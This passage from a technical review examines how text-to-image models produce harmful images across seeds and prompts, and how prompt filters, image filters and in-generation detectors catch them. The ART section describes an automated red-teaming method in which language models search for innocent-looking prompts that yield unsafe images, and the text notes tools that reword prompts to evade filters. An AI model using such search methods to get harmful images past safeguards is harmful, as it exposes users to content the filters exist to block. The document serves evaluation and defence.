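In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of problems, with about 70,000 prompts and 44 categories of toxicity, privacy and fairness. They trained their judge, ImageGuard, on 68,000 images. Two people labelled each image, and a third joined in when they disagreed. For toxicity and privacy, the benchmark reports a safety rate, the share of images that are safe. This equals one minus the average failure rate, so it does not show whether failures come from a few prompts or from unlucky seeds across many prompts.

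Leng and colleagues report more of the distribution of failure rates across prompts. They generated ten images for each of 30 Chinese prompts with a model called Janus, and the average failure rate was 18.3%. At least a quarter of the prompts had no failures, the median rate was 15%, and the worst prompt failed in six of its ten images. The observed rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. With so few images per prompt, chance alone contributes about 11 points, which leaves about 14 for real differences between prompts (18² is roughly 11² + 14²).

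Several safety papers also report a worst-case statistic, the expected maximum. Xue and colleagues calculated it by drawing 25 prompts at random, recording the highest per-prompt failure rate among them, and averaging this over 10,000 draws. In Schramowski's test of his own safety method, the strongest setting cut the mean failure rate from 39% to 9%, but the expected maximum fell only from 96% to 60%. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) also found that the expected maximum varied widely after mitigation, and attributed this to outlier prompts that still failed frequently.

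A high maximum is partly due to chance, however. If every prompt had a true failure rate of 15%, the highest of 25 estimates from ten images each would still average about 40%. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the name for a different measure. It generates one image per prompt and averages the highest classifier score among 25 images. That average reflects the classifier's confidence about single images and doesn't show how often any prompt fails.

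Tests of prompt-following have a similar gap. GenEval uses an object detector to check for requested objects, their number, colour and position, and reports the share of correct images. Its four images per prompt could also be used to calculate an any-hit rate. The Davidsonian Scene Graph benchmark (DSG) supplied the 1,060 prompts and the yes-or-no questions that Wu and colleagues used. In DSG, a question also counts as failed if it depends on something missing from the image. For example, if there is no cat, the question of whether the cat is black fails too. VQAScore, which has no fixed number of images, is the probability that a vision-language model gives to the answer "yes" when asked whether an image shows the prompt. A tester has to choose a threshold to turn this score into a failure rate.

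Tests that generate several images per prompt vary the seed, but most average the results across seeds. A test with one image per prompt can't separate the seed's effect from the prompt's. None of these tests starts from fixed noise and adds a small change to it.

### ProTIP and small changes to the prompt

*ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of small changes to the prompt rather than to the noise. The program introduces random typing errors into about 10% of the words and discards versions whose meaning differs too much from the original. It then generates images from the original and altered prompts and scores them all against the original text. An alteration counts as damaging if a statistical test finds that it lowers the scores. The prompt's robustness is the share of random alterations that are not damaging.

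The same idea could work for the starting noise z, and the test would be simpler. An altered prompt gives a different image with every seed, so Zhang and colleagues have to compare two sets of images. With a deterministic sampler, each z gives one image, so the tester can compare the image's label before and after a small change to z.

ProTIP also stops early when the answer becomes clear. In one example with 400 altered prompts, 347 proved harmless, and the program could settle 246 of these after the first of five planned batches of images. Stopping early needs special statistics, because a tester who checks an ordinary 95% limit after every image gets many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a wider margin of error that remains valid at every stage:

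$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\ln(24/\sigma)/1.8}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of alterations tested so far and σ is the accepted risk of error. The program stops when the observed robustness minus ε reaches the target. For a target of 80% at 95% confidence, this takes at least 146 alterations, even if all of them are harmless. The paper reports stopping after 70 to 100 alterations in one example. If the formula uses natural logarithms, that is too few at any confidence level, so the calculation should be checked before the method is adopted.

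### A test for redrawn seeds, random nudges and searched nudges

A single test could measure the effects of all three ways of changing the starting noise if everything else stays fixed. The tester needs a deterministic sampler, a fixed guidance scale, number of steps and image size, and a saved copy of every z. Several readers should agree that the prompts are benign, and the tester should write down the content rules before generating any images.

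| Part of the test | Change to the starting noise | Result to report | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn seeds | All of z is new | Failure rate for each prompt | Ordinary variation in the noise causes failures |
| Random nudges | A small change in a random direction | Share of safe images that become failures | Small accidental changes are enough |
| Searched nudges | A change of the same size in a computed direction | Share of starting noises for which the search succeeds | Small deliberate changes are enough |

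For redrawn seeds, the tester might begin with 200 prompts and 50 seeds each. If one image in 1,000 is harmful, the judge described above will flag about 109 of the 10,000 images, nine of them correctly, which is few enough for people to inspect them all. The tester then runs each prompt that had a confirmed failure on another 1,000 seeds. These seeds must be new because the tester chose the prompts for their failures, so the first estimates of their failure rates will tend to be too high. A prompt with no failure in the first round may still fail up to 5.8% of the time, so the tester should include some of these prompts in the second round as well.

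The random nudges can use a mixture of the old noise and a fresh draw:

$$z'=\sqrt{1-r^2}\;z+r\,z_{\text{new}}$$

At r = 0.01, this changes z by about 1% of its length, and at r = 1 it replaces z completely. For every r in between, z′ is an ordinary draw from N(0, I), so invalid noise can't explain a bad image. A tester can raise r in steps and plot the share of safe images that become failures. At r = 1, this share equals the prompt's failure rate $p_i$. If the share is already close to $p_i$ at r = 0.01, a very small change has almost the same effect as a new seed.

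In the earlier example with a flat boundary and a failure rate of 2%, a random 1% nudge turns only about one safe image in 5,000 into a harmful one. Measuring this directly would take a very large number of images. But because z and z′ are interchangeable, nudges turn safe starts harmful exactly as often as they turn harmful starts safe. The tester can therefore nudge the harmful starts from the first part of the test, and about one in 100 will become safe. Multiplying that share by $p_i$ gives the rate of crossings in each direction.

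Two controls are necessary. The first is to repeat the run with r = 0, which should give the same image each time, so any difference comes from the hardware. The second is to have people compare the two images before counting a change in label, because a nudge can change the label without visibly changing the image if the judge's score was close to the threshold.

For searched nudges, the tester starts from a random sample of safe z and allows the same size of change as for random nudges. The changed z must keep the normal length, and its neighbouring entries must remain unrelated. Each search tries many images, so it should be compared with the same number of random nudges from the same z. In the flat-boundary example, a directed 1% nudge works for about 20% of all starts, and a sample of 50 would measure this to within about 11 percentage points.

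A judge that wasn't used in the search should confirm the failures it finds, as should people who don't know which images came from the search. As with SAGE, a search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that none exist.

Public tests can search for images that are missing a requested object, which is enough to measure how sensitive a model is to its random noise. Developers and authorised evaluators can run the same kind of search for harmful images and publish how often they occur, without publishing the noise that produced them.

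## How often ordinary sampling produces harmful images

Friedrich and colleagues ran a small version of the first part of this test, in which each prompt gets many new seeds, but most of their prompts were risky. This was part of a larger experiment on whether unsafe images in the training data make a model generate unsafe images.

The researchers trained seven versions of PRX, a flow-matching model with 1.2 billion parameters, on pictures from FLUX and Midjourney. All seven used the same settings and trained for 100,000 steps. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that classifies images by safety, flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million pictures, or 1.2%. For one version, the researchers removed every flagged picture. For two others, they duplicated flagged pictures until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the set. They trained the remaining versions on the original set or on smaller ones.

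Each version then generated one image from each of 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning written to draw out harmful content. The adversarial prompts were split equally among nine categories, including nudity, violence, hate, weapons and self-harm. A large share of the test prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models, so they partly reflect what real users type. LlavaGuard and three other classifiers (LlamaGuard-3, ShieldGemma-2 and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker) each checked the images. The rates below are from LlavaGuard.

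### Sixteen seeds for each prompt

The researchers ran 256 of the test prompts, with 16 seeds each, through the version trained without flagged pictures. LlavaGuard classified 15.6% of the 4,096 images as unsafe. It classified none of the images as unsafe for 57% of the prompts, some for 40%, and all 16 for 2%.

About 43% of prompts produced at least one harmful image (the any-hit rate). The expected rate would be 15.6% if the seed made no difference and 93% if all prompts were equally risky, so both the prompt and the seed affect whether an image is harmful.

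About five prompts (2%) produced an unsafe image every time, and they account for at most about 15% of the unsafe images. The rest came from prompts that gave a safe image with a different seed. On average, about a third of the images from those prompts were unsafe.

The division into three groups is approximate. With more seeds, some prompts that never failed would probably fail once, and some that always failed would pass once. The judge also moves some safe prompts into the middle group by wrongly flagging their images. The published margin of error, 1.1 percentage points either way, is calculated as if all 4,096 images were independent. Allowing for the differences between prompts widens it to at least 2.5 points.

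This is good evidence that chance matters for many risky prompts, at least in this model. But each new seed replaced all the starting noise, so the test can't show whether a very small change would have been enough. Nine in ten prompts in the full test set are adversarial, so the test also provides little evidence about benign prompts.

Larger models also produce a mix of flagged and unflagged images from the same prompt. When Xue and colleagues ran the sexual prompts in I2P on FLUX.1 Dev, 44.6% of the prompts had at least one flagged image out of ten, but only 16.5% of all images were flagged. Among prompts with at least one flagged image, therefore, 37% of the images were flagged. The corresponding figure for "shock" prompts is 54%. Both rates are higher for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, at 44% for sexual prompts and 67% for shock prompts. A new seed therefore seems more likely to change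 the outcome for sexual content than for shock content, although their judge's false alarm rate may differ between categories.

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) used even more seeds, 20 for each prompt. They tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models, including versions modified by hobbyists, with 50 prompts for nudity, sexual acts, violence and compromising pictures of public figures. A commercial classifier rated 35.5% of the images safe on average, ranging from 18.4% for Epic Realism to 55.1% for Stable Diffusion 3. The average probably excludes the images of public figures, which make up 16,000 of the 24,000 images. The researchers considered those images generally harmless, so including them would have raised the safe share far above 35.5%.

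Schneider and Hagendorff report their results by model and category, not by prompt, so readers can't tell how much the seed affected the results. Anyone with the original labels could calculate the failure rate for each prompt.

One of their observations suggests how the seed could affect whether an image breaks a rule. In 54% of the images from prompts for male nudity, the model cropped the figure at the waist. The experiments on layout showed that framing depends partly on the starting noise, so two seeds may produce images of the same subject, only one of which violates a rule against visible genitalia.

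### Does one seed make the whole test look worse?

Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much the overall rate of harmful images varies with the seed. They retrained two of their model versions with four new training seeds each, and ran all 10,000 prompts with five generation seeds. For the version whose training pictures were 1.2% unsafe, the rate stayed between 20.6% and 22.9%. The overall rate is therefore fairly stable, like the benchmark averages for prompt-following.

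The published table of these results seems to contain a mistake. The four rates for training seed 42 with other generation seeds match, digit for digit, the four rates for generation seed 42 with other training seeds. The same is true of the version without flagged pictures. One set is probably a copy of the other, which makes the paper's estimate of how much variance comes from training and how much from generation unreliable.

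Eight retrained models remain after excluding everything that involves seed 42. In all eight, generation seed 314 produced more unsafe images than seed 1331, typically by about 2 points. This resembles the counting experiment, in which one seed did better across many prompts of the same kind. Some starting noise may make unsafe interpretations slightly more likely across many prompts, but these models share an architecture and most of their training data, so the eight results are not fully independent.

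### The contribution of the training pictures

The table gives the share of images that LlavaGuard judged unsafe for each version of PRX.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% | 25.5% |
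| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| 1.0 million | 1.2% | 0.6% | 23.8% | 21.5% |
| 1.0 million | 9.6% | 1.5% | 29.0% | 26.2% |
| 0.1 million | 1.2% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 23.5% |

Training on unsafe pictures increases unsafe output, and most of the increase comes from the first few per cent of unsafe pictures in the training set. Their share seems to matter more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of output was unsafe when the training set had about 8 million pictures, and 26.2% when it had 1 million.

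A model trained without any flagged pictures still produced 16.6% unsafe images, possibly because LlavaGuard missed some unsafe pictures in the training data. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by removing every picture that any of their four judges flagged, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Training on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, also filtered by LlavaGuard, raised it to 23.1%. They suspect that the model can combine what it learns from safe pictures into unsafe images. For example, it might learn blood-red paint and human faces separately, then combine them. If so, cleaning the training data reduces the harm that risky prompts produce but can't eliminate it.

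The cleanest version's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% after the researchers trained it further on about 3,100 attractive pictures, even though all four judges had considered those pictures safe. The researchers plausibly suggest that the model became better at making realistic images in general, including unsafe ones.

That would also help explain a trend across 17 openly downloadable models released between October 2022 and early 2026. On the same test prompts, the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm images increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat, perhaps because developers filter their training data mainly for nudity. The correlation between release date and the share of unsafe images is moderate (0.58), so a newer model isn't always less safe than an older one.

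Leng and colleagues found a similar link between ability and measured harm. On 30 long, detailed risky prompts, 28.0% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images were unsafe on average, compared with 61.3% for Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that can also generate images. They attribute part of the gap to Stable Diffusion's many damaged images.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) had already pointed to the training data in *Unsafe Diffusion*. They found that 14.56% of the images from four early models were unsafe, and estimated that between 3.46% and 5.80% of the training images were too. They could not vary that share, so the controlled training runs are much stronger evidence of a causal link. The 14.56% figure also pools results from three sets of harmful prompts and one set of harmless captions, so it would change with a different mixture.

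### Benign prompts

On safe prompts, by contrast, all seven versions of PRX stayed near 1%, which Friedrich and colleagues put at the level of classifier noise. The table supports this interpretation. Raising the share of unsafe training pictures from 0% to 9.6% multiplied the rate on adversarial prompts by 1.6. If the 12 flags on safe prompts in the cleanest version had been real harm that grew in the same way, the most contaminated version should have had about 19 flags, but it had five.

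Benign prompts could still produce harmful images at a low rate, hidden among these false alarms.

*InGuard* (2026) also covers prompts without a risky request, with newer models and much larger samples. A vision-language model judged images from five models, including FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2512. On 7,600 prompts classed as non-pornographic, the judge flagged between 0.12% and 0.53% of each model's images. The lowest rate corresponds to about nine images. On prompts that asked for pornography, it flagged between 30.5% and 76.9%.

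Rates were higher for gore, ranging across the five models from 0.42% (about 33 flagged images) to 3.20% (about 253) on 7,896 prompts classed as free of gore. If the judge made random mistakes at one constant rate, such a wide gap would be practically impossible. Either some models add gore that the prompts didn't ask for, or the judge makes more mistakes on certain models' styles. *InGuard* leaves both explanations open and warns that its rates do not measure the judge's false alarms.

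The test used seed 42 for every image, so it gives a useful first estimate of how often harmful images appear, but it doesn't measure how much the seed affects that rate.

### ART's search for safe prompts with harmful images

*ART* (2024) reports a much higher figure from a search for prompts that look safe but lead to harmful images. In its main test, 56% of the prompts written for Stable Diffusion 1.5 did so, as did 58% of those for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 63% of those for Stable Diffusion XL.

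The program uses two language models. The first writes a prompt for a chosen category of harm, and the image model turns the prompt into a picture. The second takes the picture and the prompt and generates suggestions for bringing the next picture closer to that category. The researchers trained both language models on pairs of safe prompts and unsafe images from Lexica, a public gallery. Each run started from the prompt "a pic of a cat" and lasted 50 rounds. Five runs in each of seven categories gave 1,785 prompts.

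Four text classifiers then checked every prompt, and a prompt counted as safe only if none of them flagged it. For each safe prompt, the researchers generated five images with different seeds and passed them to six image detectors. A prompt counted as a success if any detector flagged any of its images. The table shows results under the same rule for three other sources of prompts, all with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

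| Source of prompts | Prompts | Judged safe | Safe prompts with a flagged image in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of ordinary photographs (COCO) | 255 | 248 | 16 (6.5%) |
| Curiosity, a language model rewarded for explicit images | 255 | 231 | 113 (48.9%) |
| Groot, reworded versions of harmful prompts | 231 | 101 | 70 (69.3%) |
| ART | 1,785 | 1,563 | 1,004 (64.2%) |

The 56% in the paper's summary is a share of all prompts, including those that failed the text check. Among prompts judged safe, the share is 64%, slightly below Groot's. ART's advantage is that far more of its prompts pass the check.

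Most of the difference between the 6.5% for photograph captions and the 1% that Friedrich and colleagues found arises because the 6.5% counts prompts rather than images. The six detectors raised 24 flags on the 1,240 caption images. These flags were spread over 16 prompts, so between 16 and 24 images were flagged, or 1.3% to 1.9%. The researchers themselves attribute these flags mainly to sensitive detectors.

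The choice of detector affects the measured rate of harmful images even more for ART's own prompts. Q16, the general classifier that Xue and colleagues also used, flagged 21% of the images. Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which focuses more narrowly on sexual content, flagged 2.4%. A developer who cares only about what the narrower filter catches would be much less worried by the same images.

### Why a search and a random sample disagree

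Suppose that 1% of the prompts people write are fragile, meaning that they produce harmful images with half of all seeds, and that the rest never produce one. If we sample these prompts at random and generate five images for each, 0.5% of the images will be harmful and about 1% of the prompts will have at least one harmful image. If a program instead learns to write fragile prompts 60% of the time, 58% of its prompts will have at least one harmful image, even with the same model and the same five seeds per prompt.

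Both results are valid. The random sample estimates how often users meet the problem, provided that its prompts resemble what users type. The search shows that fragile prompts exist and are fairly easy to find. Its success rate depends partly on the search program, so a better program would achieve a higher rate on the same model.

ART's prompts also fall somewhere between benign and risky. A prompt can pass all four text classifiers and still hint at something harmful to a human reader. In the sexual category, for example, many prompts relied on cultural associations instead of explicit words. The program also steered its prompts towards a harmful category throughout, which an ordinary user with an innocent request does not do. I would therefore not read the 64% as a rate of unrequested harmful images.

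After ART's search ended, the researchers generated new images from new seeds, so a prompt could not succeed merely because of one unlucky draw during the search. But ART searched over words, not starting noise, and its published totals are any-hit rates, which don't show how much the seed mattered.

### Settings that change the rate

The rate of harmful images also depends on the sampler settings. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) tested this by keeping the noise seeds fixed and changing the number of steps. The researchers generated 200 images from one erotic prompt for each model and step count, and measured how close each image came to the concept of nudity. In a wider test on risky prompts, they cut standard models to 16 steps, which still gave coherent images. Almost all of their measures of unsafe content went up, and the rate measured by the nudity detector NudeNet rose by about 10% on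 average.

Developers like to use fewer steps to save time and money. A safety test at 50 steps, the number Friedrich and colleagues used, may therefore understate the risk of a product that runs the same model at 16 steps. But the finding comes from risky prompts, and fewer steps may not have the same effect on benign ones.

Other settings have less predictable effects. The ART researchers tried guidance scales from 2.5 to 12.5 and six image sizes, and the share of safe prompts that produced harmful images varied without a clear pattern. They used only 51 new prompts for each setting, so part of this variation must come from the prompts. Using the same prompts and seeds for every setting would have given a cleaner comparison.

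### Hosted systems

A hosted system such as ChatGPT is a chain of models and filters, and published tests of these systems reveal less about the role of chance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card, from September 2026, describes an automated test of the complete system with prompts designed to break its rules. The test separates safe images from unsafe ones that the system blocked, but the totals can't show whether the same prompt would fail on the next attempt. OpenAI also repeats its earlier caution that the results do not represent ordinary use. A card for a later version, ChatGPT Images 2.6, appears on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

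*ART* includes case studies of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney in which prompts judged safe still produced unsafe images despite the companies' filters. These cases show that unsafe images can reach users, but a few selected examples are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

Repeating a prompt on a hosted system would not isolate the effect of the starting noise. OpenAI had DALL·E 3 expand the user's prompt before generating the image, and if the expanded text differs between two attempts, the words change along with the noise. An outside tester can still measure how often the same request produces a harmful image, which is what matters to the user. To find out how much of that rate is due to noise, the developer would have to keep the expanded prompt fixed, vary only the seed, and record each image before it is filtered.

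## What prompt filters and image filters can catch

Hosted systems often use both a prompt filter, which checks the text before the model runs, and an image filter, which checks the finished picture before the user receives it. Only the image filter's result can change with the seed.

### Why one verdict cannot fit every seed

A prompt filter checks only the text, so it makes the same decision whatever the seed. But some prompts produce harmful images with some seeds and safe images with others. When Friedrich and colleagues ran prompts with 16 seeds each, this happened for 40% of them. For such prompts, a prompt filter used alone will either block some safe images or allow some harmful ones.

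Suppose that a prompt produces a harmful image with 15% of seeds and that users run it 1,000 times. If the filter blocks the prompt, it prevents 150 harmful images and loses 850 safe ones. If it passes the prompt, users get the 850 safe images and the 150 harmful ones. A better text classifier can't solve this, because the text doesn't contain the missing information. Even a filter with access to the exact failure rate $p_i$ of every prompt, which always chose the verdict with fewer errors, would still have an average error rate of

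$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

A prompt that always fails or never fails adds nothing to this sum, so a prompt filter can be right about it every time. The 15% prompt adds 0.15, and a prompt that fails with half of all seeds adds the most, 0.5.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) shows that risky prompts often produce both safe and unsafe images. Its dataset contains ten images for each of 7,640 prompts, which a language model wrote about sexual content, violence and five other categories. A vision-language model labelled 54% of the images unsafe, and 90% of the prompts had at least one unsafe image, so about 40% of the images from those prompts were safe.

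The example used to illustrate the seed's effect is less convincing than these totals. For one suggestive prompt, seed 0 produced a picture labelled safe and seed 1 produced one labelled sexual. Both pictures show hands, and the labels differ because the judge rated one pose as more intimate. Another judge might have given both the same label.

The researchers also compared text filters' verdicts with image labels, using one random seed per prompt. On three sets of prompts, OpenAI's text moderation tool was right about 75% to 76% of the time, and a list of banned words about 59% to 61%. Only some of these errors are the filters' fault, because the outcome also depends on the seed. The share that is unavoidable could be estimated from the dataset's ten labels per prompt, but the paper doesn't report it.

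Text classifiers are much better at recognising what a prompt describes than at predicting which picture a particular seed will produce. In the tests for *InGuard*, an ordinary text classifier matched the prompts' own risk labels in 91% of cases for pornography, 94% for gore and 97% for protected characters. The prediction test used different prompts and a different classifier, so the results are only roughly comparable.

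### When intent justifies a block

A service can also block a prompt because of what the user asks for, regardless of what the image would show. A request for a sexual picture of a named person is unacceptable even if the seed happens to produce a harmless portrait, so blocking that portrait is no real loss. This argument for prompt filters works well when the prompt plainly asks for forbidden content.

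Prompt filtering doesn't work for benign prompts, such as the picnic prompt, because there is no bad intent to detect. It is also weak for vague prompts, such as many of those in I2P, whose wording often doesn't reveal whether the user wanted the harmful reading.

Filters that look for suspicious wording also block harmless prompts. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on 1,600 benign prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. A standard text classifier wrongly flagged 38% of them. GuardT2I, which translates the encoded prompt back into plain language before checking it, flagged 26% to 33%. Latent Guard, which compares the encoded prompt with a list of harmful concepts, flagged 14% to 16%.

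When the intent is unclear, the right verdict depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let $C_h$ be the cost of showing a harmful image and $C_s$ the cost of refusing a safe one. With no image filter, blocking a prompt with failure rate p is better when

$$p\,C_h>(1-p)\,C_s\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{C_h}{C_s}>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For the prompt that fails 15% of the time, the ratio on the right is 5.7, so a service that considers a harmful image ten times as bad as an unnecessary refusal should block the prompt. The same service should allow a prompt that fails 1% of the time, because the ratio is then 99.

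### How an image filter works

The best-known early image filter is the safety checker published with Stable Diffusion. It uses CLIP, a network that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. The checker converts the finished picture, compares the result with stored lists for certain forbidden concepts, and blocks the picture if it is too similar to any of them, as set by a threshold. *InGuard* describes the checker as a filter for sexual content. A gory picture can therefore pass even when the checker works as designed, so a developer who also forbids gore needs another filter.

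Newer filters use vision-language models. LlavaGuard, the main judge in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, takes a picture and a written safety policy and returns a rating, a category and a short explanation. A developer can change what it flags by rewriting the policy, although the new rules need testing before anyone relies on them. However, these filters need a lot of computation because a model with billions of parameters has to process every picture.

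Both kinds of filter check the picture, so they can pass one seed and block another for the same prompt. Passing an uncertain prompt is then much less risky. If the image filter misses a share m of harmful images and wrongly blocks a share f of safe ones, blocking the prompt in advance is better only when

$$\frac{C_h}{C_s}>\frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{p\,m}$$

Suppose the service adds an image filter that misses 5% of harmful images and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Blocking a prompt that produces harmful images for 15% of seeds then loses 112 harmless images for each harmful one it stops, up from 5.7 without the filter. A service that counts a harmful image as ten times as bad as a lost harmless one should now let the prompt through and rely on the image filter.

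### Leakage over repeated images

Some harmful images still get past the filter. If 15% of images are harmful and the filter misses 5% of those, the chance that any one image is harmful and reaches the user is

$$0.15\times0.05=0.0075$$

or 0.75%. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance of at least one such image among K is $1-(1-0.0075)^K$. That is 3% for four images and 53% for 100.

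A filter's errors on images from the same prompt may well be correlated. These images tend to share a subject and a style, so a filter that misses one may miss the others for the same reason. For example, OpenAI's first classifier for racy images mostly overlooked small details, so a prompt that regularly puts the offending object in the background could get past such a classifier with almost every seed.

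In the extreme case, the filter misses every harmful image from 5% of prompts and none from the rest. The table compares this case with independent errors, assuming that every prompt has a failure rate of 15%.

| Images from one prompt | Chance of a leak, independent errors | Chance of a leak, errors confined to 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.8% |
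| 100 | 53% | 5.0% |

Both columns average 0.75 leaked images per 100. With independent errors, about half of the users who generate 100 images see a harmful one, and most of those see only one or two. With concentrated errors, one user in 20 sees about 15. A miss rate averaged over many prompts can't distinguish these cases, so a tester would have to run each prompt with many seeds and report the misses for each prompt.

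The errors of a prompt filter and an image filter can also overlap. Suppose the prompt filter passes the prompts behind 25% of harmful images because they look innocent, and the image filter misses 5% of harmful images. If these errors are independent, the two filters together miss 1.25%. But if every image that the image filter misses comes from a prompt that the prompt filter passes, together they miss 5%, the same as the image filter alone. This could happen with content that is subtle in both words and pictures.

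*InGuard* tests both filters together on five current open models. Without filters, between 43% and 56% of the images were unsafe, because many of the prompts asked for pornography, gore or protected characters. With a text classifier and an image classifier in place, between 1.2% and 3.0% of requests still ended in an unsafe image. Dividing the second figure by the first for each model shows that 2.4% to 6.9% of the harmful images got through, so a combined miss rate of 5% is realistic. But the conditions were favourable, because the image classifier was trained on images made with the same kind of prompts and the test covered only three categories of harm.

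The filters also blocked between 9.3% and 10.6% of requests for which both the prompt and the unfiltered picture were safe. This figure leaves out risky prompts that would have given a safe picture, while the safety rate counts every blocked request as safe. If the 15% prompt were labelled risky and a filter blocked it, all 1,000 runs would therefore count as safe, and neither statistic would show that the filter had prevented 850 safe images. A fuller test would also report how many safe images the filters block from risky prompts.

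### What should happen after a block

When a Stable Diffusion image is flagged, Hugging Face's Diffusers library has returned a black image and suggested trying another prompt or seed. Whether a new seed is good advice depends on the prompt. With the prompt that produces harmful images 15% of the time, 85% of all images are safe and 0.75% are harmful but pass the filter. Ignoring false alarms, the next image the user sees therefore has less than a 1% chance of being harmful.

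If a prompt produces harmful images with 98% of seeds, the filter passes 5% of those, or 4.9% of all images generated. Only 2% of the images are safe, so about 71% of the images that reach the user are harmful. If the user is told to try another seed whenever an image is blocked, the first image they receive is therefore more likely to be harmful than safe.

A service can tell these cases apart by counting consecutive blocks. The probability of five in a row is about 0.006% for the 15% prompt and 70% for the 98% prompt. After a few blocks in a row, the service should therefore stop accepting new seeds for that prompt and ask for different wording. The image filter's results for several seeds can thus correct a prompt filter's mistake about the text.

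A service that generates several pictures at once can either drop the ones its filter blocks or replace them. If it generates four pictures from the 15% prompt and drops the blocked ones, the user receives fewer than four in 46% of requests. If it replaces each blocked picture until four have passed, the chance that the set contains a harmful one rises from 3.0% to 3.5%. This difference is small, but it grows with the prompt's failure rate, so it is sensible to limit the number of replacements.

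### Detection during generation

An image filter can only check a finished image. Since 2025, researchers have developed detectors that check a run in progress and stop it if the result looks likely to be harmful. These detectors use the network's internal signals, which depend on the starting noise z as well as the prompt, so their results can differ between seeds for the same prompt. Liu, Zhang and Long define the detection task so that the correct label depends on the prompt, the model and the random input together.

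The detectors differ in what they check, when they check it, and how their developers decided which test cases were unsafe. A detector's score can reflect the seed's effect only if the test cases were labeled based on the images.

| Detector | Signal it reads | Time of the check | Basis of the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise | Step 5 of 50 | Source of the prompt |
| Wukong | Features inside the network | Step 10 of 50 | Finished image |
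| FlowGuard | Rough picture decoded from the latent | Step 20 of 50 | Finished image |
| CSTI | Network's responses with and without the prompt | Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | Source of the prompt |

#### IGD

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in-generation detection (IGD) in *Seeing It Before It Happens*. IGD feeds the predicted noise at step 5 into a small five-layer neural network, which classifies it as safe or unsafe. They trained the network with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,400 I2P prompts, which they treated as unsafe, and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs, which they treated as safe.

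IGD averaged 92.45% accuracy across plain prompts and prompts that other researchers' tools had altered to evade text filters, and 91% on the plain prompts alone. When it caught 95% of the unsafe plain prompts, it also flagged 26% of the harmless captions, which is far too many for a public service.

The labels make even the 91% hard to interpret. The test counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, whatever picture it produced. If about 39% of I2P images are harmful, as in the original test with the very similar Stable Diffusion 1.4, a perfect detector of harmful images would score only about 70% on this test. It would correctly pass all the captions, but passing the other 61% of I2P runs would count as errors. To reach 91%, IGD must have flagged at least 82% of the I2P runs, including many that would have ended in safe pictures.

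IGD therefore behaved much like a prompt filter that takes its input from inside the model. It may have succeeded partly because of differences in style, since I2P prompts come from users of an art generator and the captions describe photographs. The results at other steps fit this suspicion, because a detector that recognised the emerging picture should have improved as the picture became clearer. Instead, accuracy fell from 91% at step 5 to 81% at step 15, then recovered to 90% at step 50.

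#### Wukong

Wukong reads features from the main network of Stable Diffusion XL at step 10. It reuses the cross-attention layers to measure how strongly each region of the image matches each of seven concepts, such as violence and self-harm. A small trained network then converts these measurements into a probability for each kind of harm.

A check at step 10 might be enough because a diffusion model settles the content of a picture early. In one demonstration, Liu, Zhang and Long used a prompt about blood in a bathroom for the first step and a prompt about a dog on grass for all the later steps. The finished picture still contained blood, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

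Wukong's predictions matched the labels of the finished images 94.5% of the time on the researchers' own dataset, 85.8% on I2P and 92.3% on a third set. The best text filter reached about 75–76% on each. These results are better evidence than IGD's score that the detector responds to the actual picture. But Wukong had trained on images from one of these datasets, while the researchers used the moderation tools without further training. A text-only classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of Wukong's advantage comes from the seed rather than the training.

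The paper also claims accuracy comparable to that of image filters, but according to its appendix, the researchers made no direct comparison. The time saving is clearer: a run that Wukong stops at step 10 takes about 1.9 seconds, while the paper's timings for the separate parts of a full 50-step run add up to about 7.9 seconds, before any image filter.

#### FlowGuard and the problem of early noise

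Ordinary image filters fail on unfinished pictures. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) decoded latents at step 20 of 50 and tested several existing filters on the results. One flagged every picture as unsafe, and LlavaGuard flagged none of the unsafe pictures from two of the nine models.

FlowGuard is a classifier trained for unfinished, noisy pictures. Instead of the full decoder, it uses a linear formula with as few as 12 parameters to turn the latent into a small, rough image. A filter then removes fine-grained noise. Training began with nearly finished pictures and moved gradually to noisier ones.

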